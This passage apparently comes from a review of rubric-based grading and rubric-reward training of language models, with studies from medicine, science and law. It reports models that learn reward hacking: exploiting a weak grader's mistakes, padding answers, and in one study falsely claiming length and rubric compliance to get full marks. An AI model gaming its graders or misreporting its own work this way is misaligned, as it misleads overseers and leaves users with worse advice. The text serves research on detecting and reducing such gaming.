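The scores ordered systems better than they ordered individual reports, as one would expect from averaging over many questions. Even for systems, a tau of 0.40 means that about 30% of the pairs were in the wrong order, ignoring ties. Tau rose to 0.70 when Hwang and colleagues left out Elicit, a system that the benchmark rated higher than the experts did. The researchers suspect that reformatting the reports spoiled Elicit's presentation, but leaving out the system with the most disagreement would improve almost any correlation.

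The experts agreed on only 55.0% of the pairs, so the score could hardly have matched all of their preferences. The figure is low partly because it counts a disagreement when one expert chose a tie and the other preferred an answer. The experts also valued different things. One's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave more weight to citations.

In a smaller test with 60 pairs of reports, the rubric's coverage measure agreed with the experts' overall preferences only 25.0% of the time, but with the same experts' direct ratings of coverage 58.3% of the time. The rubric seems to measure coverage moderately well, but coverage has little to do with which report these experts preferred.

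Hwang and colleagues also found that both experts and scores agreed less when the systems were close in quality. This matters most at the top of the scale. The survey of rubrics by Chen and colleagues explains that yes/no criteria, which check whether something is present, can separate poor answers from acceptable ones but are worse at separating good answers from excellent ones.

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight. A good answer has a 92% chance of meeting each one, and an excellent answer has a 96% chance. If the criteria are independent, the good answer gets full marks 43% of the time and the excellent one 66% of the time. In 29% of comparisons, both get full marks and the rubric can't separate them. On average, the excellent answer scores only 4 points higher out of 100, less than the 10 points that one wrong verdict would add or remove. Two weaker answers with chances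 of 40% and 60% would be 20 points apart on average.

The later versions of Hyperscribe ran into this limit. Harder criteria would spread out the scores again, but they wouldn't have solved the problem in *JudgmentBench*, where most individual criteria failed to separate the levels even though the lawyers' scores covered the whole range. Comparison has no maximum score, but it also becomes less reliable as answers get closer in quality. Distinguishing the best answers matters especially in training, which pushes a model towards its highest-scoring answers.

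### Do the scores predict real outcomes?

Even if rubric scores match expert judgment, they could rise without any benefit to users. Medicine has a well-known version of this problem, in which a treatment improves a laboratory measurement but leaves patients worse off.

*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared rubric scores with sales at a Chinese matchmaking company. Parents contact the company to find partners for their adult children, and consultants try to sell them a paid service. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 60 text conversations with human consultants, 25 of which had ended in a sale, on seven qualities from 1 to 5.

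| Score | Correlation with a sale |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the parent needs | 0.368 |
| Pacing (when to press ahead or wait) | 0.354 |
| Remembering earlier parts of the conversation | 0.018 |
| All seven qualities, equal weights | 0.272 |
| All seven qualities, new weights | 0.351 |

The equal-weight total predicted sales less well than the best individual qualities did. The researchers attribute this to dilution, in which qualities unrelated to sales add variation that hides the useful part of the score. When they gave pacing a weight of 40% and memory a weight of zero, the correlation with sales improved. But they chose those weights using the same 60 conversations, so the improvement may not carry over to new ones.

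The conclusion that memory is irrelevant to sales is also too strong for such a small sample. With 60 conversations and an observed correlation of 0.018, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.27. Cause and effect are also uncertain, because a parent who already wants to buy may answer questions more willingly, which would make the consultant look better at finding out needs. In an earlier pilot of 14 conversations, higher scores went with fewer sales, but mainly because the sample mixed successful human consultants with an AI system that had made no sales.

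A sale is also the company's goal and may not be the parent's. Different qualities might have mattered if the researchers had measured whether the parents were satisfied a year later. Choosing an outcome, like choosing criteria, means judging whose interests count. In law, even the obvious outcome, winning the case, is a poor measure of a brief's quality. Yang and colleagues note that a weak brief can win and a strong one can lose because the facts are against the client.

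In a larger study, *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice*, Han, Hamstra and colleagues (2023) followed 9,340 physicians from their last year of training into their first year of practice. Those whose ratings for professionalism or communication had been below the target for graduation were more likely to receive complaints from patients. Expert ratings can therefore help predict later behaviour with real patients. But these ratings came from training, so the result doesn't show that scores on an exam checklist predict complaints.

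Neither study tests whether people get better results from a model with a higher rubric score. To test this directly, researchers could randomly assign users to one of two models with different scores on a benchmark such as HealthBench, then compare what the users did, for example whether those with urgent symptoms sought care in time.

### A theorem about fixed rubrics

Some of the failures above come from particular rubrics that experts could improve. But Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024) prove in *CARMO* that for any finite list of criteria, however carefully chosen, there is some possible definition of quality that the list completely fails to measure.

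Let c₁ to cₙ be the scores on n criteria and R the true quality of an answer. A rubric estimates R by multiplying each score by a weight a and adding a constant b. The theorem states that for any fixed set of criteria, there is an R that varies between answers and for which

smallest possible average of (R − a₁c₁ − … − aₙcₙ − b)² = variance of R

The left side is the average squared error with the best possible weights, and the right side is the error from giving every answer the same average score. For this R, the rubric is useless whatever the weights, and its scores have no correlation with quality.

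The proof treats each criterion as a direction in space, so n criteria cover at most n dimensions. With enough different answers, the space has more than n dimensions, so at least one direction is at right angles to every criterion. Gupta and colleagues let R point in that direction. A case with one criterion and four equally common answers shows how this works.

| Answer | Tells the user to call an ambulance | True quality |
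|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1 |
| 2 | yes | 0 |
| 3 | no | 1 |
| 4 | no | 0 |

Average quality is 0.5 whether or not the answer mentions an ambulance, so the criterion provides no information about R. This would happen if, for instance, an answer's quality depended only on whether it rhymed.

The example also shows that the theorem proves little about rubrics in practice. It guarantees that some objective defeats the rubric, but possibly one that nobody has. Gupta and colleagues say they don't intend it to refute fixed criteria in real settings. The theorem involves no probabilities over objectives, so it doesn't establish the stronger claim in Chen and colleagues' survey that the chance of a fixed rubric staying aligned with true quality approaches zero as tasks become more diverse. The proof also works for any other fixed score, including a single overall rating, so the theorem gives no reason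 to prefer such a rating to a rubric.

A developer's general list of criteria, such as "clear, accurate and detailed", may not suit every kind of task. Detail may be useful in a legal memo but harmful in emergency advice. Gupta and colleagues therefore have a model write new criteria for each prompt, which improved accuracy by 2.1% on a test of choosing the better of two answers.

HealthBench and most other expert-written benchmarks already use a separate rubric for each task. The theorem still applies to them, since all the rubrics together form a finite list. But in the theorem, the criteria are fixed first, and an objective that they miss is found afterwards. An expert who writes a rubric for one question starts with what a good answer to that question should achieve and then chooses criteria to match. The rubric therefore doesn't need to cover a strange objective such as rhyming, but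 in practice the expert may overlook something important or be unable to express it as a criterion. The rubrics in *JudgmentBench* were also specific to each task, and their scores still barely recovered the intended order.

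## What does a model learn when it is trained on rubric scores?

A model trained on rubric scores learns to cover more of the rubrics' criteria. It can also learn to write long answers with more mistakes, and to get credit from a careless grader for things it never wrote. In one medical experiment, graders preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but the same graders preferred the version from before training when they didn't use it.

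### From scores to a changed model

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that behaviour that earned a high reward becomes more likely. Most studies of rubric rewards use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a model write 16 answers to the same question without seeing the rubric. A second model graded each answer against the rubric, which gave a reward between 0 and 1. GRPO then compares each reward with the others in the group:

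advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a model writes four answers about the feverish, confused father, and they earn 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.21, so the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The method makes every word of the best answer a little more likely and every word of the worst a little less likely. It repeats this for thousands of questions.

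Training uses only the differences between scores within the group, so a grader that is equally lenient towards all the answers does no harm. If it is more lenient towards some of them, the model learns to write more answers like those.

The reward also applies to the whole answer, so if the best answer contains an unnecessary paragraph about vitamins, training makes that paragraph more likely too, even though it earned no points. Since the model's input doesn't include the rubrics, it can't tailor its answer to a particular criterion. It can only learn habits that earn points across many questions, somewhat like the exam candidates who asked extra questions in case there was a mark for them.

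### Evidence that the training helps

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions, using rubrics that GPT-4o had written from reference answers. In relative terms, the model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than one trained on a grader's direct ratings from 1 to 10. A version trained on science questions scored up to 7% higher, also in relative terms, on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. In the most successful version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single rating instead of adding up points.

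The smaller improvement, on the multiple-choice test, is more convincing because that test has an answer key, which makes it much harder to exploit. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers both in training and on HealthBench, so a model that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would have kept that advantage on HealthBench.

In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues compared physician-written rubrics with model-written ones by training on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and testing on 1,000 others.

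| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Direct rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics did no better than those a model wrote with access to a reference answer. The rubrics the model wrote without one were hardly more useful than a simple rating against the reference answer.

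Physicians made a clearer difference in *ClinAlign*, where Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 draft rubrics for 7,034 real medical questions and 111 physicians review the material. The physicians' work took 632 hours and cost about $15,000. A small model scored 40.6% on HealthBench before training, 46.9% after training on the drafts and 51.0% after training on the physicians' revisions. On a separate test of safety and ethics, the model trained on the drafts did slightly better, scoring 85.3% compared with 81.7% for the model trained on the revisions.

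The best evidence for rubric training comes from Goel and colleagues' study of research plans, because 25 machine learning experts compared plans from the original and trained models. The same experts also judged the rubric items.

| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
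| Which is sounder? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with fewer needless steps? | 36.4% |

When all three experts for a goal agreed, they chose the trained model 31 times and the original twice. But the improvement was modest, from 7.3 to 7.9 on a ten-point scale, and the plans became more complicated as they became more thorough.

Goel and colleagues also penalised any plan over 750 words, because early runs had produced much longer plans. They checked progress with a stronger grader, Claude 4 Sonnet. After about 120 training steps, the training grader's scores kept rising but Claude's no longer rose with them, and the later plans contained more superfluous detail. The experts therefore judged a version from step 100. Their preference is good evidence for rubric training with a length limit and an early stop, but it doesn't show what happens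 without them.

### When the grader is wrong

Reward hacking means raising the score while moving away from the quality the score was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. The grader may give credit for criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or it may correctly apply a rubric that leaves out something important.

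To study grading mistakes, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong grader for each. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used. The strong grader was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs considerably more to run. At regular checkpoints, a panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers with the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect the training.

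The weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria when grading answers from the untrained model, and the strong grader agreed on 92.1%. During training with the weak grader, that grader's scores rose steeply, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. During training with the strong grader, the two sets of scores stayed close together.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the problem with an exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria that the training grader now marked as met but had not marked as met at the previous checkpoint. They then calculated how much of this new credit the whole panel rejected:

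exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel models reject) ÷ (weight of all new credits)

If the grader newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. This estimate is cautious because all three models must reject a credit for it to count.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
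| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two thirds of the new credit was for things the panel agreed were not in the answer. In the same setting, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so a larger model didn't avoid the problem.

The rate can be misleading by itself. Random grading mistakes create some new credits at every checkpoint, and once real progress slows, these mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits even if the model isn't exploiting anything. But random mistakes would not make the training grader's scores keep rising while the panel's stay flat. Together, the two results are good evidence that the model was learning to exploit the grader.

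The loss also appeared on HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 was the grader. When the model was trained with the weak grader, its score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450. When it was trained with the strong grader, its score reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at step 450. Training with the weak grader therefore helped at first, but most of the later training was wasted or slightly harmful.

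### Three kinds of grading mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader gave credit and the whole panel did not. GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups. The table illustrates the groups with invented criteria for the feverish father.

| Mistake | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
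|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Names three warning signs | Names two |
| Treating something implied as if it were stated | 34.6% | States that fever with sudden confusion can mean sepsis | Says only that this could be serious |
| Matching the topic but not the exact claim | 29.4% | Tells the user to call an ambulance | Suggests seeing a doctor soon |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the types of mistake occurred in almost the same proportions. Those proportions also hardly changed during training. The model produced more and more answers that triggered the same types of mistake, rather than answers that triggered new ones.

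Some cases in the second row may be disagreements about the standard rather than mistakes by the grader. Physicians who graded answers for *ClinConsensus* also disagreed about whether an implied point should count. The grader is more likely to be wrong when the panel is unanimous, but three models can share a stricter reading than many physicians would adopt.

A model can also exploit rubric grading more crudely, by claiming success. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on science questions. After training, 75.2% of its answers contained phrases that referred to the rubric or praised the answer's own correctness, structure or length. The model got full marks for one physics derivation by describing the steps, claiming that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and adding that it met the rubric criteria. When the researchers told the same grader not to give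 credit for such claims and had it regrade the suspicious answers, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

Before reinforcement learning, this model was trained to imitate answers that a larger model had written with access to the rubric, which may have started the habit. Wang and colleagues prepared another model by having the larger model guide it word by word through its own answers. Only 1.7% of that model's answers contained such phrases, and regrading barely changed its score. Both models were trained with the same reward, so what a model learns from a rubric also depends on the habits it already has.

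Real graders have many weaknesses at once, which makes it hard to trace what a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by deliberately adding a known weakness. They added 0.5 to an answer's normal grade whenever it had a certain feature, such as self-praise or particular words. In six of eight runs, the model learned to produce the rewarded feature, and its total reward kept rising while its normal grade stalled or fell. Training on HealthBench questions raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bonus, but lowered it to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise.

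The model tended to find a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones, as expected when every part of a successful answer is rewarded. The planted bonus was probably much larger than most natural biases, so the experiment shows how a model comes to exploit a grader but not how often this happens in practice.

### A signal for when to stop

Few developers can afford to have three leading models check every stage of training. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a warning signal that needs no grader, the self-internalization gap. The gap measures how differently the model would write if it could see the rubric.

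The model first writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then calculate how probable the model finds each of these answers with the rubric and without it, averaged over tokens (words or parts of words):

gap = log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric

If a typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap in log probability is ln 0.40 − ln 0.50, or −0.22. The gap should move towards zero during training, because the model increasingly writes without the rubric what it would write with it.

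In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak grader, the gap stopped closing midway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked. The weak grader's scores peaked at or near the end, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen no reason to stop.

Stopping when the gap peaked would have had only a small practical benefit in these runs. Mahmoud and colleagues calculated that, in the medical runs with the weak grader, it would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for training until the weak grader's scores peaked.

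The gap also can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because it only measures how far the model has learned the rubrics' criteria. With the strong grader, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, so it didn't show how the quality of the answers was changing.

### When the rubric is incomplete

Mahmoud and colleagues used 500 questions to compare the original model's answers with those of the model from the end of the medical run with the strong grader. The three panel models judged each pair of answers with the rubric and again without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not.

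The same three models made both judgments, so careless grading can't be the main explanation. The panel also rated the answers on six qualities from 1 to 7 without the rubric. The table shows how much the ratings of the trained model's answers differed from those of the original model's answers, on these questions and on HealthBench.

| Quality | Change, 500 medical questions | Change, HealthBench |
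|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 | −0.24 |

On the 500 questions, the trained model improved only in completeness, and its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. In a comparison of all four runs, overall quality fell with both graders, but less with the stronger one. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

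The judges without the rubric were still instructed to rate conciseness and relevance, to pay special attention to false claims, and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Different instructions might have produced a smaller reversal. The result shows that the rubrics and a reasonable general standard lead to opposite preferences, but not that every sensible reader would prefer the shorter answers.

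### Points for inclusion, few penalties

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics reward. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 questions. Presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, made up 90.2% of the weight. Criteria about avoiding faults, such as false statements or invented details, made up 8.6%, and the rest fit neither group. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault-avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

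This imbalance is understandable, since rubric writers can list the facts a good answer should mention but cannot list every false or irrelevant thing a model might say.

Suppose an extra paragraph has a 20% chance of earning a 5-point criterion and a 10% chance of containing a mistake. A mistake loses 5 points if the rubric has a criterion that covers it, which happens one time in ten. The paragraph then gains 0.2 × 5 = 1 point on average and loses 0.1 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.05. The model therefore scores higher on average if it adds the paragraph, and continues to gain by adding more until it runs out of things that might earn a point.

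The trained model's answers changed in this direction. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), make more factual claims (0.44) and contain more incorrect claims (0.20). But the proportion of claims that were incorrect was almost unrelated to the presence score (−0.01), so the additional errors seem to come from the larger number of claims rather than from lower accuracy per claim.

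Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these are correlations. They did not train a second model on rubrics with more penalties to see whether the problem would shrink. An earlier result from Gunjal and colleagues suggests that penalties alone may help little if a model writes them. When they removed all the criteria about pitfalls from their model-written rubrics, the trained model's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that models are bad at predicting which mistakes another model will make. The score also might not reflect an improvement from the penalties, because HealthBench gives most of its weight to presence criteria.

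### How far the results apply to physician-written rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues trained their models only on rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection of model-written rubrics. They used HealthBench's physician-written criteria only to test the finished models. In those tests, a weak grader again made progress stall and reverse. The panel's preference also switched again when it judged without a rubric, but the effect was weaker. Among the 718 HealthBench comparisons without a tie, the panel preferred the trained model 68% of the time with the rubric and the original model 57% of the time without it.

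HealthBench's criteria are also less one-sided, with presence criteria making up 76.1% of the weight and criteria about avoiding faults 22.5%. This may be why the reversal is smaller there. The exploitation rate and the three kinds of grading mistake come only from the model-written rubrics.

We therefore don't know whether training on physician-written rubrics would make answers worse in the same way. Gunjal and colleagues trained on such rubrics but reported only the rubric score. Lyu and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring, because their model, trained on the physicians' revisions, also improved from 15.0 to 39.7 on Arena-Hard, where a model judges answers to difficult general questions. But those questions are not medical, and training usually stopped within about 20 steps because scores had levelled off by then.

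Another limit is that the panel consists of models. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. The members' macro-F1 was between 79 and 81, within the range of agreement between human experts. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training grader, scored 80 in both fields. Measured against the experts, it was therefore as accurate as the panel used to catch its mistakes, so some of the 15–21% exploitation under the strong grader may be the panel's errors.

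*Rubric Dropout* (2026), which also compares a training grader with a stronger one, partly answers this objection. It argues that being too strict by a constant amount lowers all of a grader's scores, but can't make them fall while the other grader's rise. This doesn't rule out a bias that changes during training. If the panel dislikes long answers, for example, its bias would grow as the answers get longer, which they do during training.

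Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each model only once, so chance could have affected the results. They tested larger models for exploitation of the weak grader, but tested the effects of an incomplete rubric only on the 7-billion-parameter model. Current commercial models are far more capable and may gain points in other ways.

The later paper *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) addresses the problem of single runs by repeating each training run three times, using models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. On HealthBench, the smaller model's score on the conversation-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on the consensus criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The pattern was the same in every run and at both sizes.

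In one test, the user wrote only "My baby has a fever". The trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that conversation, one of which required the reply not to bury its advice to seek care in a long text. Stopping training early would not have prevented the decline, since more than half of it came in the first 50 of 300 steps. The researchers blame additive scoring more than missing penalties. They took their medical training rubrics from RubricHub, so their experiment doesn't show whether other rubrics would have the same effect.

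When two models judged the answers without any rubric, their preferences depended on the subject. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In medicine both judges preferred the untrained model, as in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, but in writing they almost always preferred the trained one, so rubric training doesn't make answers worse in general. In science the judges reached nearly opposite conclusions about the same answers, so whether training looked like a clear success or a clear failure depended on the judge. Only experts could settle such a conflict, and among these studies only Goel and colleagues had experts compare a model's answers before and after training.

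## Which changes to a rubric reduce gaming?

A developer can make a rubric harder to game without rewriting its criteria. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training a small medical model with additive scoring raised its score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria but more than halved its score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which were not used in training. When the researchers changed only how the points were combined, the model avoided about a third of that loss, and its score on the conversation-specific criteria rose slightly more than it had with additive scoring.

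### Easy points and hard points

Under additive scoring, a response that meets a criterion gets its full weight, whether the criterion is easy or hard. Deciding whether a baby's fever needs urgent care takes clinical judgment, which a small model may lack, while reminding the user to give fluids takes almost none. If the two criteria have similar weights, training can raise the reward fastest by teaching the model to add that reminder and many others like it.

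Before training the model, the researchers looked for this incentive by editing its answers to 300 medical questions and recording how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. A paraphrase with the same meaning changed the reward by 1.1 points, so changes of about a point are probably noise. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a risky and unnecessary test changed the reward by only 0.3 because no criterion penalized doing so, and deleting the answer's most important advice lowered it by 0.9. A model could therefore replace its key advice with the name of a checklist item and get a higher reward.

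This test is cheap enough to run on any rubric in advance, but it can only find tricks that the tester thinks of.

### All or nothing within a group

Grouped scoring sorts the criteria into a few groups and pays for a group only if the answer meets everything in it:

group verdict = 1 if the answer meets every wanted criterion and commits none of the faults, otherwise 0

score = (sum of the weights of groups with verdict 1) ÷ (sum of the weights of all groups)

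The weight of a group is the sum of its criteria's weights, ignoring minus signs. The two answers about the feverish father, which tied under additive scoring, now get very different scores.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency: calls an ambulance (10), no unsafe drug (8) | yes | no |
| Other advice: asks about duration (5), mentions fluids (3) | no | yes |
| Additive score | 10 ÷ 18 = 0.56 | 10 ÷ 18 = 0.56 |
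| Grouped score | 18 ÷ 26 = 0.69 | 8 ÷ 26 = 0.31 |

Answer B can no longer use its other points to make up for the dangerous drug within the emergency group.

Grouping also lowers the reward for learning to meet one criterion when the model often misses the others, and raises it considerably when the model usually meets them. Suppose a group has four criteria of equal weight and the model always misses one. Under additive scoring, learning to meet that one earns a quarter of the group's points. Under grouped scoring, the gain depends on how often the model meets the other three. If it meets each of them half the time, independently, the gain is 0.5³, or 12.5% of the group's points. If it meets each of them 90% of the time, the gain is 73%.

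One disadvantage is that an answer that meets three of a group's four criteria earns nothing for that group. GRPO learns only from differences in reward between answers to the same question, so a model that never meets all the criteria in a group learns nothing from that group. When the researchers merged each rubric into a single group, all the answers received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets.

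The full method, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups and rewrite each group as a short paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that makes an answer fail the group whatever else it contains. In the editing test, recommending the needless test now lowered the score by 5.8 points. Deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 2.2, perhaps because many of the answers had already failed the relevant group and could not lose more points there.

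One training question comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turned its 32 criteria into four groups:

| Group | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recognising the emergency | 59 |
| Explaining the possible causes | 118 |
| Describing the tests to expect | 36 |
| Communicating clearly | 20 |

An answer that presents the situation as non-urgent fails the first group but can still earn 174 of the 233 points (75%) from the others. Possible causes count for twice as much as the emergency, only because the original checklist had more points for them. The main remaining way to game ProRubric is to make up for failing one group with points from the others.

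Grouping also makes a badly chosen criterion more harmful. In the same example, an answer fails the emergency group if it doesn't tell the user not to eat or drink. An answer that sends the user straight to hospital but leaves this out gets no credit for recognising the emergency.

### How much the change recovered

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model three times with each reward.

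| Reward | Consensus score | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Additive | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Additive, lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Additive, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

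ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost under additive scoring without losing coverage, but its consensus score was still far below the untrained model's. The researchers describe this as a trade-off, because the untrained model gives cautious answers that miss most of the specific criteria.

An overall rating, in which the grader read the unchanged checklist and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10, worked just as well. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it scored slightly higher than ProRubric (47.6 versus 45.8). A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group also did about as well as the strict one. The benefit therefore seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately, rather than from the all-or-nothing rule. However, an overall rating doesn't show a developer which criteria earned the reward, and a confident style may sway the grader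 too much, as in clinical exams.

Reweighting the rubric didn't reduce gaming. The researchers tripled the weights of critical criteria and removed the points for formatting and duplicates. Tripling a weight makes a hard criterion more valuable, but responses can still earn points by meeting the easy ones.

A rubric written as a computer program can include more elaborate rules. In *ExecRubrics*, Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) had models translate criteria into code that can include prerequisites and exceptions. For example, if a patient is allergic to penicillin, the program could reward alternative antibiotics and penalise recommending amoxicillin. On pairs of HealthBench answers, the best programs picked the physician's answer 53% of the time, compared with 52% for a model grader using ordinary criteria and 50% for guessing. The programs ran far faster than the model grader, but they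 used general criteria, not HealthBench's specific ones. Dhole and colleagues warn that a model could learn to trigger a program's checks without giving good advice, and they haven't tested the programs as training rewards.

### Length, grader and data as other explanations

The trained model's answers were about four times as long as the original model's, so their length could have hurt the consensus score. Halving the limit on answer length made the answers 42% shorter but raised the score by only 1.1 points. This rules out the simplest version of that explanation, but the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the original model's. Every run with rubric rewards also penalized answers over 4,096 tokens, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen without that penalty.

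Another control used a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its original word probabilities. A strong penalty brought the additive model's consensus score back to 49.3, but coverage rose only to 28.4, so the model had learned little. With a moderate penalty, ProRubric had a consensus score of 48.0 and coverage of 30.5, compared with 27.9 and 27.7 for additive scoring. Its answers averaged 4,900 characters, compared with 12,300 for additive scoring. ProRubric with a moderate penalty looks like a better compromise than ProRubric alone, although the researchers decided to emphasise such settings only after seeing the results.

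The loss appeared with every grader, but its size varied. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced the scores in the table. With GPT-5.6-luna as the grader, the untrained model scored 33.7 on the consensus criteria, the additive model 14.4 and ProRubric 20.3. Under additive scoring, the loss was 28.1 points with DeepSeek as the grader but 8.2 with a grader from the same family as the one used in training. A developer who checks progress with a grader from that family may therefore miss most of the loss.

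DeepSeek is an imperfect stand-in for physicians. Its macro-F1 against their verdicts was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for a typical physician and 0.71 for GPT-4.1. It also wrote ProRubric's groups, which might have favoured ProRubric, but the consensus score changed by less than two points when another model wrote them.

To test whether the training data were at fault, the researchers trained a model to imitate answers from the same collection as the rubrics, each the best of six by rubric score. This model scored 66.3 on the consensus criteria, well above the untrained model, and 35.1 on HealthBench overall, about the same as ProRubric's 34.7. Choosing good answers by rubric score and copying them was therefore safer here than reinforcement learning on the same kind of score. Outside the consultations, however, accuracy fell from 65.2% to 59.5% on a multiple-choice medical exam and from 41.1%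 to 36.0% on a science test.

### Subjects where additive training helped

Blind comparisons favoured the answers produced after additive training in writing and dialogue. The researchers also had DeepSeek rate answers in all four subjects on the same general criteria, such as whether the answer deals with the main request first and includes only useful material. The table shows how these ratings changed relative to the untrained model.

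| Subject | Additive | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

The science result depends on how much a reader values brevity. DeepSeek chose the trained model's science answers in 262 of 300 comparisons, but almost none of those answers passed its criterion on avoiding repetition and unhelpful material. Greater completeness outweighed the extra length when DeepSeek compared whole answers, but couldn't make up for it when DeepSeek rated each quality separately.

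Part of the difference between subjects seems to come from the criteria. Many medical criteria require only a mention, so naming an item raises the reward. Science criteria tend to require a derivation, and in 195 of 300 cases naming an item didn't change the reward. Even so, adding relevant but unrequested material gained 10.8 to 22.7 points, depending on the subject. The researchers don't know why writing improved. They also can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric, because the science rubrics had about 7 criteria per question and the others about 30.

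ProRubric isn't always the better choice. On ResearchQA, which rewards broad surveys of the scientific literature, it scored 61.1, compared with 62.9 for additive scoring. It tended to summarise the main methods and leave out rarer ones, which is a disadvantage when the user wants a complete list.

### More penalties

If rubrics reward inclusion too generously, an obvious remedy is to add negative criteria. In the invented example, the extra paragraph raised the score on average because the rubric covered only one mistake in ten. A general criterion against false statements would cover all of them. If the paragraph has a 10% chance of containing a mistake and gains 1 point on average, that criterion would need a weight of −10 to cancel the gain.

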